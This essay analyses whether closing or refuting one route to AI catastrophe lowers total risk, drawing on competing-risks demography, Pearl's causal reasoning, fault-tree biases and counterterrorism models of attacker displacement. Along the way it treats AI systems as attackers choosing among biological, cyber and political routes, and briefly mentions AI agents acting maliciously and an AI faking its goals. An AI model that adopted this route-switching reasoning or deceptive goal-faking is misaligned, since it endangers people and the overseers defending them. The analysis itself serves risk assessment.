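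Extra years are valuable to the people who live through them, and they may also give people time to find a permanent solution. Suppose researchers have a constant 2 percent chance each year of finding one. With all three routes open, the probability that the catastrophe comes first is 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 60 percent. With one route closed, it is 2 ÷ (2 + 2), or 50 percent. The closure therefore lowers the eventual risk by 10 percentage points. Without any chance of a solution, it would only delay a catastrophe that was certain to happen eventually.

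How much time a closure gains depends on how quickly the other routes lead to catastrophe. If a capable system already exists and each of three routes leads to catastrophe at a rate of once a year, closing one lengthens the average wait from four months to six. That is a 50% increase, but two extra months may not be enough to do much. Proponents who expect a very capable attacker have similar speeds in mind, and if they are right about the speed, delay adds little to the value of a closure.

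### What curing cancer would add

Demographers face a similar problem when they ask how much longer people would live if doctors could cure one disease. Everyone dies eventually, so a cure can only postpone death, and its value depends on what would kill the patient next.

Keyfitz (1977) reported in *What difference would it make if cancer were eradicated?* that, at 1964 death rates, eliminating cancer would have added 2.265 years, or about 3 percent, to the life expectancy of American men. Cancer caused about 18 percent of American deaths, which suggests that a cure would cut deaths by 18 percent. But the people it saved would die of something else, which suggests that it would achieve nothing in the long run. Keyfitz called this the *Taeuber paradox*, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it. The first argument is right about the months just after the cure. The second is too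 strong, because years may pass before the people saved develop another fatal disease.

Keyfitz noticed that the gain from eliminating two diseases together differs from the sum of the gains from eliminating each alone. Similarly, closing one of the three steady routes adds 17 years to the average wait, but closing two adds 67. Keyfitz therefore proposed measuring the effect of a small reduction in each cause of death, which is what medical research usually achieves. By that measure, preventing 1 percent of cancer deaths would have raised men's life expectancy by 0.03 percent, and preventing 1 percent of all deaths at every age would have raised it by about 0.2 percent. These small effects do add up across causes, but they measure something different from the Shapley value, which divides the credit for complete elimination.

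The value of fighting a disease changed as medicine made progress against others. For American men in 1930, preventing 1 percent of deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs did slightly more for life expectancy than preventing 1 percent of cancer deaths. By 1964, the effect for cancer had grown by more than half, while the effect for tuberculosis had shrunk to a sixteenth of what it was because the disease had become rare. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* similarly estimates that eliminating cancer would have added 2.02 years to a Japanese man's life expectancy in 1965 and 3.84 years in 1995. Cancer may also have become more common as the population aged, so progress against other diseases need not explain the whole increase.

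Even so, Keyfitz expected diminishing returns from future cures, which seems to contradict the first table, where every closure was worth more than the one before. He expected this because the remaining diseases differed from those already cured. Medicine had already dealt with many infections that killed young people, and the people it saved had decades to live before anything else was likely to kill them. The remaining diseases mostly strike in old age and, as Keyfitz put it, "crowd one on the other". Curing just one of them gains little because another would soon kill the same person, although curing all of them would gain a great deal.

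If routes to AI catastrophe resemble diseases in this respect, the most valuable route to close is one that opens long before the others. Closing it gains the years until the next one opens, just as curing tuberculosis gained the years until the diseases of old age. Routes that all open at about the same level of capability are more like the diseases of old age, and closing one of them gains little time.

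Keyfitz also considered that cancer and heart disease might just be different ways in which ageing cells fail. If so, eradicating either might make little difference, and the right target would be ageing itself. He calculated his figures by assuming that the causes of death are independent, but he thought people saved from cancer would probably be more prone than average to other diseases, so he treated the figures as upper limits.

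The benefit of avoiding a disease also depends on how people avoid it. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives the example of a lifelong heavy smoker who died of lung cancer at 54. If chemotherapy had saved him, his risk of heart disease would have stayed as high as before, and he might not have lived much longer. If he had never smoked, that risk would have been lower too, and he might have gained many more years. Either would have prevented his death from lung cancer, but only never smoking would have removed a risk factor shared by several causes of death.

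### Why records of past causes can't settle the question

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that a record of when each individual died, and of what, can't by itself show how far the causes of death depend on one another. However closely the causes are connected, some set of independent causes would have produced the same record. So when a model that assumes independence fits the data, the fit is not evidence that the causes are independent.

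Suppose two factories each have ten machines break down, five from fault A and five from fault B. In the first factory, the machines that had fault A would otherwise have run for another twenty years. In the second, they would have broken down from fault B the next day. Eliminating fault A would gain twenty years for each of those machines in the first factory and only a day in the second, even though the two factories have identical breakdown records. The value of eliminating a fault depends on what would have broken the machine next, and that isn't in the records.

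The resulting errors can be large. Tsiatis constructed an example with two causes of death in which, with his stronger degree of dependence, someone exposed only to the first cause would have a 61 percent chance of surviving five units of time. An analyst who had a perfect record of deaths from both causes but assumed the causes were independent would calculate 17 percent. In this example, people who would survive one cause longest tend to be the most vulnerable to the other, so the analyst underestimates the benefit of eliminating the second cause. When the same people are vulnerable to both, as Keyfitz expected with cancer and heart disease, the analyst overestimates the benefit.

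*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which researchers can get around Tsiatis' result if they know characteristics of each individual that affect the risks, such as age or smoking. But they have to assume a particular form for those effects. *Long-term survival of cancer patients compared to heart failure and stroke* notes that studies of competing causes still usually assume the causes are independent, although smoking contributes to heart disease, stroke and several cancers.

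There is no record of AI catastrophes to analyse, and even a record of smaller attacks would not show how many attacks closing one method would have stopped. If half of all known attackers had used that method, the record still would not show how many of them could have used another. Better evidence would come from cases where somebody closed a method and researchers could follow what the attackers did next.

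## Refuting a route and closing a route

Evidence about what attackers do after a route is closed would test step (4) of the proponents' argument, but not step (5), that refuting one route should barely lower anyone's estimate of the total risk. Step (5) doesn't follow from step (4), even though a closed route and a route that never worked are equally useless to an attacker, because closing a route changes what attackers can do, while refuting one changes only what people know.

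The computer scientist Judea Pearl built his theory of causation around a distinction of this kind. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, so someone who sees the needle drop should expect rain. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger should not, because the finger has replaced the air pressure that normally moves it. Pearl calls reading the needle *observing* and pushing it *intervening*, and he writes the two probabilities differently:

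P(storm | needle low) = chance of a storm, given that the needle is low

P(storm | do(needle low)) = chance of a storm, given that somebody forced the needle low

Closing a route is an intervention, whereas refuting one means observing that it would never have worked. The reason it would have failed may affect other routes too, just as low air pressure affects both a barometer's needle and the weather.

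### One route closed, and the same route refuted

Suppose nobody knows how hard it is for a capable attacker to cause a catastrophe, and two possibilities seem equally likely. Each of three routes works with probability 80 percent in the easy world and 10 percent in the hard world. Within either world the routes are independent, and attackers can still switch freely between them, so one working route is enough.

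The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 percent in the easy world and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent in the hard one. The average is about 63 percent.

Closing route A leaves two routes. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent in the easy world and 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent in the hard one. The closure is no evidence about which world this is, so the two worlds remain equally likely and the overall chance is the average, 57.5 percent.

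Suppose instead that people learn route A would never have worked. The chance of this was 20 percent in the easy world and 90 percent in the hard world, so the chance that this is the easy world falls from 50 percent to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 percent. The total is now 18 percent of 96 plus 82 percent of 19, or 33 percent.

| | Chance that the world is easy | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 63% |
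| After closing route A | 50% | 57.5% |
| After learning that route A would never have worked | 18% | 33% |

Closing route A lowers the total by less than 6 points, while refuting it lowers the estimate by about 30. Most of the difference arises because the failure of route A is also evidence against B and C.

Further refutations would take the estimate from 33 percent to 13 and then to zero, while further closures would take the risk from 57.5 percent to 45 and then to zero. Each successive closure lowers the risk by more, while each successive refutation lowers the estimate by less. The first refutation therefore has the largest effect here, whereas in the forum debate about the saboteur, the first of ten might have had almost no effect.

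This happens because the routes share a cause. If each had an independent 45 percent chance of working, closing A and refuting A would both lower the total from 83 percent to 70. If the routes are mutually exclusive, refuting one lowers the total slightly less than closing it does. In the earlier example of three such routes, closing A left 20 percent. Learning that A would not work would leave 22 percent, because the other two would become slightly more likely.

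A stronger shared cause widens the gap. Suppose each route works 99 percent of the time in the easy world, which is closer to what proponents have in mind. Closing route A then lowers the estimate by only 4 points, while refuting it lowers the estimate by 44, from about 64 percent to 20. Refuting it has a larger effect because route A would almost certainly work in the easy world, so its failure is strong evidence that the world is not easy.

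Proponents can answer that they never thought the two worlds equally likely. But even someone who is 95 percent sure of the original easy world starts with a total of about 96 percent, which would fall to 92 percent if route A were closed and to 81 percent if it were refuted. The two would lower the total equally only for someone completely certain which world this is.

### When a refutation carries over

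The 33 percent figure is right for someone who learns that route A would never have worked but doesn't learn why. Learning why can change the figure a great deal.

Suppose route A fails because attackers can't get a material that no other route needs. This *local* reason is just as likely in the easy world as in the hard one, so the odds between the two worlds stay even and the estimate falls only to 57.5 percent, the same as if someone had closed the route. Suppose instead that route A fails for a *general* reason, which is that experiments in the physical world are slow and no amount of intelligence removes the need to run them. If this were enough to show that the world is the hard one, the estimate would fall to 27 percent even without any route being refuted.

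How strongly refuting one route counts against the others depends on how much likelier the obstacle to that route would be if the others were hard than if they were easy. A proponent who dismisses a refutation as irrelevant is claiming that the obstacle would be equally likely either way. That claim about the obstacle may be true, but the existence of other routes doesn't establish it.

Even a local reason can count against the judgement of whoever proposed the scenarios, as it did for the woman who switched from boilers to sandbars. It should carry less weight when others have independently reached the same conclusion.

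Critics who want to lower the whole estimate can also give reasons that apply to many routes at once. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps in premises that most attack scenarios share, rather than disputing individual scenarios. One premise is that very capable AI systems will pursue goals relentlessly. Grace replies that a system could be useful without being relentless. She imagines one made of a huge number of if-then rules, which reliably tidies a house but never looks for new ways to make it tidier. If relentless systems are hard to use without causing damage, buyers may prefer systems like this one.

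Another premise is that an AI's goals will be disastrously different from human ones. Grace doubts this too, because systems trained on many examples tend to match them closely. Image generators trained on photographs, for example, almost never leave the nose off a face. She makes an important exception for an AI that only pretends to have the goals its makers wanted, because its real goals could be almost anything.

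If either objection is right, the risk from an AI acting on its own is lower across the biological, cyber and political routes at once. Neither objection does much to reduce the risk from people who use AI as a weapon, since they supply the bad goal themselves. Grace presents her objections as gaps that somebody may be able to fill, and one of them looks weaker than it did in 2022. She described a possible future in which demand is mostly for systems that transform inputs without pursuing any outcome. The AI agents in the Axios article, some of which acted autonomously and maliciously, don't fit that description.

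Real refutations, general or local, can also be wrong. Suppose a critic finds an apparently fatal flaw in 90 percent of the routes that wouldn't work, but also in 30 percent of those that would. In the two-world example, a flaw this critic finds in route A should lower the estimate from 63 percent to about 47 percent, compared with 33 percent if we knew route A wouldn't work.

### Which scenario the critic chose

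The example also assumes that the critic examined route A without knowing how it would turn out. Critics usually choose their targets, and a critic who looks through all three routes for one that fails will probably find one. At least one of the three fails 49 percent of the time even in the easy world, and almost always in the hard one. News that such a critic has found a failure should therefore lower the estimate only to about 50 percent. With ten scenarios to search, the critic would succeed 89 percent of the time in the easy world, and people would learn very little from the discovery.

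A critic should learn more from defeating a route that the proponent chose because they thought it would work than from defeating one picked at random. If a proponent could always recognise a working route, they would name one whenever it existed, so the failure of the named route would mean that none works. Real proponents can't do this, and they may choose an example because it is vivid or easy to explain, so its failure doesn't rule out the other routes.

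In the dispute over nanotechnology, Yudkowsky can't easily dismiss his microscopic machines as a throwaway example, because he had offered them as a lower bound. And titotal doesn't seem to have picked the weakest scenario to attack, since the post dealt with titotal's own field. But the scenario failed mostly for reasons specific to nanotechnology, and a stalled research programme there is weak evidence about hacking or politics. It also shows only that people haven't made the technique work, not that an AI couldn't. A fair reader should still lower the estimate somewhat, mainly because Yudkowsky treated this scenario as a safe minimum and it now looks doubtful.

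Yudkowsky and Soares were more careful in their book and didn't offer its extinction story as a prediction. Proponents who say this in advance lose less if a critic refutes the story, but they also gain less if it survives. Anyone who would raise their estimate for the other routes on learning that one route would work must lower it on learning that it wouldn't. In the two-world example, learning that route A would work raises the chance for each of the others from 45 percent to 72 percent, and learning that it wouldn't lowers that chance to 23 percent.

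The same rule applies to critics who cite the RAND study. Vermeer's team reported on all three of its routes, including pathogens, where the result went against its hypothesis. If the study had found one clear failure and one clear success, the chance of the easy world in the example would rise from 50 to 64 percent. A critic who cites the finding on nuclear war as a reason to doubt other routes must also count the finding on pathogens as a reason to believe in them.

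The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI doesn't have to keep to those three fields. We therefore can't conclude that the total risk is zero, but the failures in those fields may still be evidence about the routes nobody examined. To dismiss that evidence, the Observatory would have to argue that the reasons for the failures were specific to those fields.

### Routes missing from the list

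Proponents can still reply that nobody can list every route. Suppose the two-world example has a fourth, unlisted route that is as likely to work as the others. Closing the three listed routes leaves a total risk of 45 percent. Refuting all three leaves about 11 percent, because three failures in a row would be very unlikely in the easy world. The reply is therefore strong against a government that has closed every known route, but much weaker against a critic who has refuted them all for reasons that aren't purely local.

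People tend to neglect what isn't on a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a diagram with three branches missing, and the instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

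Failures from the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". Few of them did. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, including those for professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average:

| Who saw a shortened diagram | Branches missing | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
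| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students and mechanics who saw the shortened diagrams gave most of the omitted branches' share to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged the car less likely to fail to start.

The "should have received" column comes from the answers of people who saw the full diagram, and nobody checked those answers against real cars. The experiment therefore shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. The students might also have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. That assumption would be less excusable for the mechanics, because they already knew about ignition faults.

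Experts who draw such diagrams also leave things out. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. Such cases are a good reason to leave room in an estimate for unlisted routes, but they don't show how much, and someone who has just heard a long list of AI scenarios may already have left too much.

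### Lists that inflate the total

Describing one route in three ways adds no risk. Suppose the cyber route has a 10 percent chance of working, and someone lists it as three attacks, on banks, power companies and telephone networks, although all three depend on the same software flaw. Giving each attack a 10 percent chance and treating them as independent produces a total of about 27 percent, but the true figure is still 10 percent. If none of the attacks could work without the others, they are one route.

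Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. In the two-world example, one refutation lowers the chance of the easy world to 18 percent. A critic who refutes three descriptions of one route and counts them as three separate failures would lower it to 1 percent.

Even the way a diagram is drawn can have this effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch to be more important when the diagram split it into two. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later made this kind of result central to *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so an event generally seems more probable when it is described in more detail. They called adding this detail *unpacking*. In one experiment, people estimated that natural causes accounted for 58 percent of American deaths. Other people, who judged the parts separately, estimated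 18 percent for cancer, 22 percent for heart attacks and 33 percent for other natural causes, for a total of 73 percent.

One explanation is that people take a question as a hint that the answer must be large. To rule this out, another experiment had participants take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. They knew the number was random, yet the average estimates for the different numbers still added up to more than 100 percent.

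Doctors make both errors, underestimating the probability of unlisted diagnoses and overestimating that of listed ones. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them judged the probabilities of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined average of 69 percent. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31 percent from the first group and 16 percent from the second.

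Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164 percent. When medical students considered only whether a patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99 percent. The excess therefore seems to come from dividing the possibilities into more than two, which people have already done when they start a dispute with a list of routes.

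Lists of possibilities can also change decisions. In a case of fever and headache, 20 percent of medical students recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause. The share was 32 percent when the description of the same patient also named four more serious possibilities. Readers may likewise underestimate other AI scenarios after reading only one, or overestimate the total risk after reading twenty.

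Giving each route its own probability can instead make the overall outcome seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants marked how likely infection seemed on an unnumbered scale, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56 for people told of one kind of flea, 61 for those shown a list of seven kinds, and 48 for those shown the list with each kind's own small probability.

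In another of their experiments, some people read that a medicine caused headaches in 70 percent of patients through one protein. Others read that the figure was 70.001 percent, because a second protein added 0.001 percentage points. The second group thought a headache less likely. A proponent who names many routes without numbers may therefore raise people's estimates, while an analyst who gives each one a small probability may lower them, even if the two agree about the total.

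Redelmeier and colleagues don't think there is a simple solution, but they advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail and to spell out the alternatives to whichever one they have in mind. For AI risk, that would mean listing the ways an attack could fail as carefully as the ways it could succeed.

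## How attackers choose among routes and switch

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that an attacker who finds one route closed takes another that works. This requires the routes to overlap and the attacker to decide to switch. Routes can overlap even if nobody is choosing between them. For example, a house can have both faulty wiring and a leaking gas pipe, and repairing the wiring doesn't change the danger from the pipe. When an attacker can switch, closing one route can make an attack by the next more likely than it was before. But the attacker may not switch if the next route is too expensive or doesn't serve their purpose.

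### One attempt or several

A simple model of that decision gives each route a value:

value of a route = chance of success × payoff − cost

The payoff is what success would be worth to the attacker. The attacker takes the route with the highest value, or gives up if doing something else is worth more.

Suppose routes A, B and C have independent success chances of 50, 45 and 10 percent, with equal payoffs and no costs. An attacker with one attempt takes route A, so the total risk is 50 percent. Closing A sends the attacker to B and saves only 5 points, but closing B as well saves another 35. An attacker who can try every route in turn is more dangerous, and the first closure does much more good:

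| Routes closed | Risk from one attempt | Points saved | Risk if the attacker can try every route | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | | 75.3% | |
| A | 45% | 5 | 50.5% | 24.8 |
| A and B | 10% | 35 | 10% | 40.5 |
| All three | 0% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

If an attacker makes a single attempt, closing the best route reduces the risk only by the difference between that route and the next best one. Closing route C first would not reduce the risk, because the attacker would not have used it anyway.

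Which column fits AI better depends on what happens after a failed attack. An AI system has one attempt if people would discover it and shut it down after a failure. The risk is closer to the higher figures if a failed attack could go unnoticed, or if many systems attack, as in Sotala's scenario of half-capable AIs that each fear being overtaken.

Costs can change which route an attacker prefers. Suppose success is worth 100 to the attacker, and the three routes cost 30, 10 and 12 to try. Their expected values are then 20, 35 and −2, so the attacker starts with route B even though A is more likely to work. Closing B alone raises the total risk from 45 to 50 percent, but closing both A and B reduces it to zero, because the attacker gives up rather than try route C at a loss.

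### How much of a closure's benefit survives

The *apparent benefit* of a closure is all the harm that the blocked attempts would have done. Some of those attempts may reappear by another route, and the share that do is the *displacement rate*, d. If r is the average harm of a displaced attempt divided by the average harm of a blocked one, then

share of the apparent benefit kept = 1 − d × r

If 60 percent of the blocked attempts reappear on other routes and each does half the harm it would have done on the closed one, the closure keeps 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent, of its apparent benefit. If each does twice the harm, the result is 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, so the closure increases total harm by a fifth of its apparent benefit. With 60 percent displacement, the closure breaks even when each displaced attempt does about 1.67 times the harm it would have done on the closed route.

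The formula gives the same answers as the earlier examples. When a single-attempt attacker moves from A to B, d is 1 and r is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.9, so the closure keeps a tenth of its apparent 50 points. In the example of 1,000 futures, closing the biological route blocked 50 catastrophes, and in 40 of those futures the attacker could switch to another route. That makes d 0.8, and with r at 1, the closure keeps a fifth of its apparent 5 points.

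People who say that closing one route changes little are implicitly claiming that d × r is close to 1. The result is quite sensitive to that value. If half the single-attempt attackers gave up when they found route A closed, closing it would save 27.5 points instead of 5.

### What attackers lose by switching

An attacker who was already using the best available route can't do better after losing it, because the other routes were available before. But "better" here is judged by the attacker's aims, which may differ from what the defender wants to prevent. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, warns that guarding some targets could push terrorists towards attacks that are harder for them, or bring them less publicity, but kill more people. Something like this seems to have happened when airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of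 Counterterrorism Policies*, report that terrorists mainly turned from hijacking to kidnapping, which caused more casualties.

The two measures agree for an attacker who wants only the catastrophe and doesn't care what resources it takes. The attacker's next route is then no more likely to succeed than the closed one, so r can't exceed 1 and a closure can't backfire. An AI system determined to eliminate humanity would be roughly this kind of attacker, provided it had judged its routes correctly.

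Attackers who haven't found their best route can gain from a closure that forces them to look for it. Analysts can also misjudge which route is best, as Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show with invented data on two methods:

| Attackers | Successes by method X | Successes by method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
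| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each kind of attacker succeeds roughly twice as often with Y as with X. Y looks harder in the bottom row only because most of the people who try it are ordinary attackers. An analyst who sees only that row would expect attackers who move from X to Y to succeed about a quarter as often. Suppose defenders block X and 60 percent of the attempts reappear as Y, with the same mix of attackers. The closure would leave the defenders 9 percent worse off, although the analyst would expect it to keep 86 percent of its apparent benefit.

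Brown and Cox don't explain why the elite attackers mostly use the method that works less often. The attackers may value something besides success, or they may not have noticed that the other method works more often, since only 11 of them have tried it. The defender needs to know which, because attackers who prefer their usual method for some other reason may give up when they lose it.

### Relative prices, resources and complements

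Economists treat attack methods rather like goods that a group buys with limited money, people and time. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler explain that guarding against one method increases the resources it requires relative to the others, which gives the group a reason to use it less and other methods more. Seizing the group's money or capturing its members leaves it with fewer resources for every method.

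An increase in the resources one method of attack takes, relative to another, doesn't determine how much attackers will switch. Suppose a group has 48 units of resources and divides them equally between two methods. An attack by X takes 3 units and an attack by Y takes 2, so the group carries out 8 attacks by X and 12 by Y. Defences then double what an attack by X takes. If the group thinks Y is nearly as good, it may drop X and carry out 24 attacks by Y. If it keeps dividing its resources equally, it carries out 4 attacks by X and still 12 by Y. If it insists on all 8 attacks by X, it has nothing left for Y. Halving the group's resources, with X still taking 3 units, would leave it with 4 attacks by X and 6 by Y if it divided them equally.

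Methods are *substitutes* if they can replace each other and *complements* if each makes the other more useful. A group may rob banks to pay for bombings, and an AI system might break into computers to get money or information for a different route. Closing one complement also reduces attacks that use the other. If blocking ten cyber attacks prevents three equally harmful biological ones, the displacement rate is effectively −0.3, and the closure achieves 130 percent of its apparent benefit. Routes listed as alternatives can be complements, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can switch.

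Reducing an attacker's resources has drawbacks. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a backlash after the United States bombed Libya in 1986, in which attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for about three months. Governments may also leave this work to one another, because weakening a terrorist group protects every country it threatens. A government can instead reward peaceful behaviour, which makes violence relatively less attractive. But the rewards may also leave the group with more to spend on violence, so attacks fall only if the first effect is larger.

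### Attack probabilities that change with the defences

If attackers choose among routes, the probability of each attack depends on the defences. The US Department of Homeland Security largely ignored this in 2006, when it ranked 28 biological agents by terrorism risk. It used *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method from nuclear safety that traces the steps leading to an accident and gives each step a probability. Experts estimated probabilities for the terrorists' decisions in the same way as for the other steps.

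In 2008 the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, recommended against using the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment until the department had corrected it. The council found mathematical errors, but its more basic objection was that experts supplied the probability of terrorists choosing a particular attack, when the analysis should have produced it. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the council's report, gives an example. If a discovery completely changed the estimate of how much harm a biological agent could do, the department's model would not change the probability that terrorists would choose it.

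The council wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent opponents who watch the defences and pursue their own goals. In one model it suggested, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment has made available. Such models assess the defences against attacks designed to get around them, so the estimate of risk tends to be cautious. The council didn't expect the models to predict what terrorists would do.

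Ezell and several colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in 2010. As Brown and Cox quote them, they held that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, and that terrorism is no different from natural hazards in this respect. Their formula multiplies three estimates:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Ezell and colleagues considered the resulting expected harm a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Brown and Cox objected that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can react to the estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking might choose the third, expecting the defender to have prepared for the top two and judging the bottom two too difficult. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker reacted to it. Another attacker, unsure what would work,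 might copy the experts' first choice, which would make even a random ranking come true.

Keeping the estimates secret wouldn't remove the problem, because the attacker may learn other things that the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can try only one of two plans, which have success chances of 60 and 30 percent. Undefended, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each.

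If the attacker can't investigate further, the 60 percent plan is the obvious choice for both sides, and the defender should concentrate on it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether that plan will work. In the 40 percent of cases where it won't, the attacker tries the other one. The defender should then protect against both:

| Defence | Lives saved on average if the attacker can't investigate | Lives saved if the attacker can investigate the 60% plan |
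|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on the 60% plan | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Protect against both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

Investigating raises the attacker's chance of success from 60 percent to 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 72 percent, the same as if it could try both plans. An attacker with only one attempt can therefore be as dangerous as one with several if it learns enough beforehand. An attacker can also fail less often by waiting until success looks likely, though the wait may be long.

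Brown and Cox also claim that the risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans thoroughly, because some attacks then never happen. This seems mistaken. The attacks that don't happen would have failed, and the chance of a successful attack is 72 percent, compared with 60 percent for an attacker who can't investigate at all.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for knowledge they themselves lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The counterexample shows that the formula can mislead, but not how often it does.

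The example is also consistent with Ezell's basic point about probability. A defender who knows that the attacker can investigate the stronger plan can calculate a 60 percent chance of an attack by that plan without knowing what the investigation will find. The danger is in holding that probability fixed while comparing defences. In Pearl's terms, the defender needs the probability of one attack given an intervention that blocks another, and past frequencies of attack don't provide it.

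When defenders don't know what an attacker might learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. Here that means protecting against both plans, since no attack could then kill more than 200,000 people. If defenders concentrated on one plan, an attack using the other could kill a million.

### Dividing defences when attackers respond

Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) analyses how a government should divide a budget when terrorists choose their target after it has spent the money. Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) proves that in a model of this kind the defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently.

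In the example of routes A, B and C, suppose each $1 million spent on a route lowers its chance of success by one percentage point, and the defender has $25 million. If the defender spends it all on A, A's chance of success falls to 25 percent, but the attacker switches to B and the total risk falls only to 45 percent. Spending $15 million on A and $10 million on B lowers both to 35 percent, which reduces the total risk by 15 points instead of 5. Elga's rule leads to similar choices, although the dangers in that model don't react to what the defender does.

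Powell finds that when an attacker considers two targets equally attractive, it strikes the one whose loss would hurt the defender less. If the attacker were going to strike the one whose loss would hurt more, the defender could redirect the attack by protecting that target very slightly more.

In one version of Powell's 2007 model, the government can spend money on border defence, intelligence or operations against terrorists, which can protect every target. *Shared-cause measures* like these act on something that several routes have in common, so the attacker has no unaffected route to switch to. In the three-route example, lowering every route's chance of success by a tenth would reduce the total risk from 50 to 45 percent, as much as closing route A completely. Powell also considers threats such as disease, which can come from terrorists or from a natural outbreak. Preparing for an outbreak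 still protects people from natural disease even if terrorists switch to another route.

Powell's last version deals with a government unsure which targets the terrorists prefer. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) study this problem in more depth in *Choosing What to Protect*, using the model Bier described in 2005. The attacker sees how well each target is defended and strikes one. The defender can only guess how much the attacker values each, so strengthening one target makes an attack on the others more likely.

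It can then be best to leave a minor target undefended, even if an attack there would certainly succeed. Bier thinks this applies to American security grants, which guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the total regardless of its risk. Making a minor target more secure can even increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose a successful attack would kill 100 people at a major target and 20 at a minor one, and attacks on the major target succeed 50 percent of the time. Half of attackers value the two targets equally, and the other half value the minor one three times as much because it is famous. If attacks on the minor target succeed 10 percent of the time, both kinds of attacker strike the major one, and the expected number of deaths is 50. If the defender lets that rate rise to 20 percent, the attackers who prefer the minor target strike it instead, and the expected number of deaths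 falls to 27.

Weakening one route to lure attackers away from another works here only because half of the attackers care about fame. Someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would ignore the minor target, so the tactic is unlikely to help against an AI system that seeks the catastrophe itself.

Bier and colleagues also find that one central defender does better than separate defenders who each protect their own target. Separate defenders have no reason to count the attacks they deflect onto other targets. In the three-route example, an agency responsible only for route A could claim to have removed a 50 percent risk by closing it, even though total risk fell by 5 percentage points.

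As the number of targets grows, defending them remains worthwhile only if the number of valuable targets is limited. This partly supports the objection that nobody can list every route. But an attacker with a single attempt gains nothing from having many poor alternatives. If routes A and B were closed, adding a hundred routes like C would leave the risk at 10 percent, while adding one route like B would raise it to 45 percent.

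The best defence also depends on how much the attacker values giving up. Bier and colleagues show that the best allocation doesn't move steadily in one direction as that value rises. The three-route example suggests why. If giving up is worth nothing to the attacker, the defender can only make the attack less likely to succeed. If it is worth as much as a 30 percent chance of success, spending slightly more than $35 million on A and B stops the attack. If it is worth as much as a 60 percent chance, the attacker gives up even if the defender spends nothing.

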